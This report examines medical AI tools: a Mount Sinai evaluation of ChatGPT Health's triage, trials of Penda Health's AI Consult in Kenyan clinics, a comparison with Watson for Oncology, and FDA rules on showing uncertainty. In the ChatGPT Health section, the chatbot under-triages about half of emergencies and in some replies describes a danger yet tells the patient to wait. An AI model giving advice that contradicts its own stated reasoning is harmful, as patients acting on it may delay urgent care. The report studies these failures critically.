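### ChatGPT Health in an emergency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Less than seven weeks later, *Nature Medicine* published a study that Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the first independent safety evaluation of the product. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai wrote 60 patient descriptions and gave the chatbot each one under 16 different conditions, which produced 960 replies. Three physicians had independently decided how urgently each patient needed care.

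AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health did well on cases of moderate urgency, but recommended too little urgency for 52% of emergencies and too much for 65% of non-urgent cases. (Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives error rates of 48% and 35%, which appear to be the shares ChatGPT Health got right.) It recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to seek an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

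Playing down the symptoms made less urgent advice much more likely, with an odds ratio of 11.7. An odds ratio of that size would raise a 10% chance of such advice to about 57%.

Some replies gave the wrong advice even though they contained the right warning. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that in a case of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but told the patient to wait. Kirichenko and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between reasoning models' written reasoning and their final answers.

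Doubt should also affect medical advice differently from play on *Jeopardy!*, where an unsure player stays silent. If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, an assistant should send the patient to hospital whenever the chance of an emergency exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. It should advise waiting a day or two only when it has good reason to rule an emergency out, even though that advice sounds cautious.

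OpenAI had said in a news release that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). That is a fair limit, but bad advice about whether to go to hospital can harm a person even if it includes no diagnosis or treatment. Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, also said that such tools are needed because many people have limited access to health care.

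The test strongly suggests that the product was unsafe to rely on in some emergencies, but it doesn't show how many people the product harmed. All the patients were invented, and the 960 replies came from 60 stories, which makes them much weaker evidence than replies to 960 separate cases. Reports differ on how many people were using the product. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* gives an OpenAI figure of around 40 million US adults a day, while Pye (2026), in *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*, describes a release to a small group of early users. The larger number probably covers health questions to ChatGPT in general.

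### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check its staff's work. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, a program called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means the model found no concerns, yellow triggers an alert the officer can ignore, and red opens a message the officer has to acknowledge. The officer makes all final decisions.

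*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, which randomly gave about half of its clinicians a decision support tool called AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which ones had involved the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the study's other figures, they made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% for clinicians without the tool, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

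The researchers also checked whether the colours meant anything, by comparing the last colour of each visit with the physicians' ratings.

| Last colour | Errors in history-taking | Errors in choice of tests | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours ranked visits in the right order for three of the four kinds of error, but were useless for the choice of tests. Green was weak reassurance for every kind of error, since physicians judged that a third of the treatments it accompanied contained an error. Some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because two physicians rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

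Useful warnings had little effect until Penda worked on how staff used them. In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings left about as many problems unresolved as colleagues whose warnings were hidden. Penda then made the program faster and more reliable, coached staff and showed each of them how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. The extra care lengthened visits to a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0.

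OpenAI paid for the study, and seven of the 18 authors worked there. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a stricter test from 2025, a randomised trial. Researchers outside both organisations led it, although three Penda employees were among the authors. The trial followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers to see whether their treatment failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

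The trial confirmed that officers with AI Consult recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. Independent experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 3.1% as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% as plainly unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, and the experts considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Ignoring good advice seems to have been a bigger problem here than accepting bad advice.

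Some reports that AI Consult helped are credible. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that it had led her to refer an infant whose heart problem she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. In the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who couldn't see the program's output, which had included several red alerts about the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues count this death among the events that the alerts might have prevented. That is plausible, but about 40% of all visits in that group ended with a red alert, so a red alert in the record of a death is weaker evidence than it seems.

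Neither study found a patient harmed by the advice, but both could easily have missed rare harms. The trial's AI group had 4,693 patients and no such case, which shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,600. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, there could still be up to about 250 cases annually. OpenAI also cites an earlier audit of 100 outputs that found none harmful, but if 1.1% of outputs were plainly unsafe, an audit of that size would miss them all about a third of the time. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance "safe" in their abstract, but later caution that the trial was too small to establish this for rare, severe harms.

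### How this compares with Watson for Oncology

AI Consult and Watson for Oncology both put advice in three colours in front of clinicians who had limited time to check it.

| | Watson for Oncology | AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on local cases | Hospitals compared it with their own doctors, mostly by agreement | Penda tested it on its own patients and wrote Kenyan guidelines into its instructions |
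| Display of doubt | Colours for the evidence behind a treatment | Colours for the seriousness of a possible mistake, with a reason |
| Monitoring after launch | Customers' complaints, which became public through a leak | Counts of unresolved alerts, and a review of every safety report |
| Independent evaluation | No randomised trial | A randomised trial led by outside researchers |
| Claims in marketing | A sales representative spoke of "even new approaches" to cancer care | OpenAI and Penda projected 22,000 fewer visits with diagnostic errors a year |

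The largest improvement is in monitoring. Penda ran AI Consult invisibly for half of the clinicians, so it could record what the program would have advised without influencing them. Many of Watson's concordance studies lacked such a record. AI Consult was also easier to adapt than Watson was to retrain, because Penda could change the instructions to a general model. Clinicians still complained that it lacked Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks, and that it recommended drugs they couldn't get.

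There has been less progress on showing doubt. Like Watson for Oncology, AI Consult gave no probabilities, but Korom and colleagues published an error rate for each colour, which none of the concordance studies did for Watson. A clinic could show those rates next to the colours, so that a green tick labelled "one diagnosis in five still wrong" would be harder to mistake for approval.

OpenAI and Penda's marketing claim was better supported than IBM's because it rested on physicians' ratings of real visits. But those ratings measured errors in written records of the visits, and the later trial didn't find that patients recovered more often. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Epocrates that turning better decisions into measurable benefits for patients is much harder.

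ChatGPT Health looks more like Watson for Oncology, since its first independent evaluation came after launch and found dangerous advice. That evaluation came within weeks instead of years, partly because outsiders could test a public chatbot without a hospital's cooperation. OpenAI marketed its product more carefully than IBM did, though its disclaimer fits poorly with the name ChatGPT Health. Penda is also a favourable example, because it had used electronic records since 2017 and regularly audited its clinicians' work. Clinics without such records or audits may get worse results from the same program and never find out.

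### US rules on showing uncertainty

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates some medical software as a device, which can mean that a company needs permission to sell it. Since 2016 the law has exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions, set out in the agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must use medical information, and must make recommendations to health professionals. It must also let them check the basis for each recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. None of these conditions requires the software to state how likely it is to be wrong.

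In its earlier guidance, from 2022, the FDA warned that people may rely too much on software that gives one answer instead of a list, according to RAPS. But *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the same guidance treated software that gave a risk probability or risk score as a device. The list of diagnoses with percentages that IBM demonstrated in 2011 would have addressed the FDA's warning, but the percentages would probably have made the software a regulated device. A company that wanted to avoid regulation therefore had a reason to leave them out.

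In January 2026 the FDA deleted the statement about probabilities and scores. It also said it would not enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the guidance doesn't explain how developers should decide when only one option is appropriate. These changes make it easier to show doctors a probability, or a single answer with no alternatives.

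The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they validated the software and show clinicians relevant "knowns/unknowns" about the patient. A figure for the software's own reliability would fit well with this information. The guidance is not binding and does not address AI specifically, and Covington found no new policy on health chatbots for the public. Software for patients doesn't qualify for the exemption for clinicians' software, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk products.

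In August 2026, the agency took up generative AI separately, asking for comments on how to assess such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). Patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds, Reuter (2026) reported that November in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is reasonable for testing before sale. After sale, a developer would need the clinics' help. Penda, for example, learned from its own patient records that its staff were ignoring good warnings.
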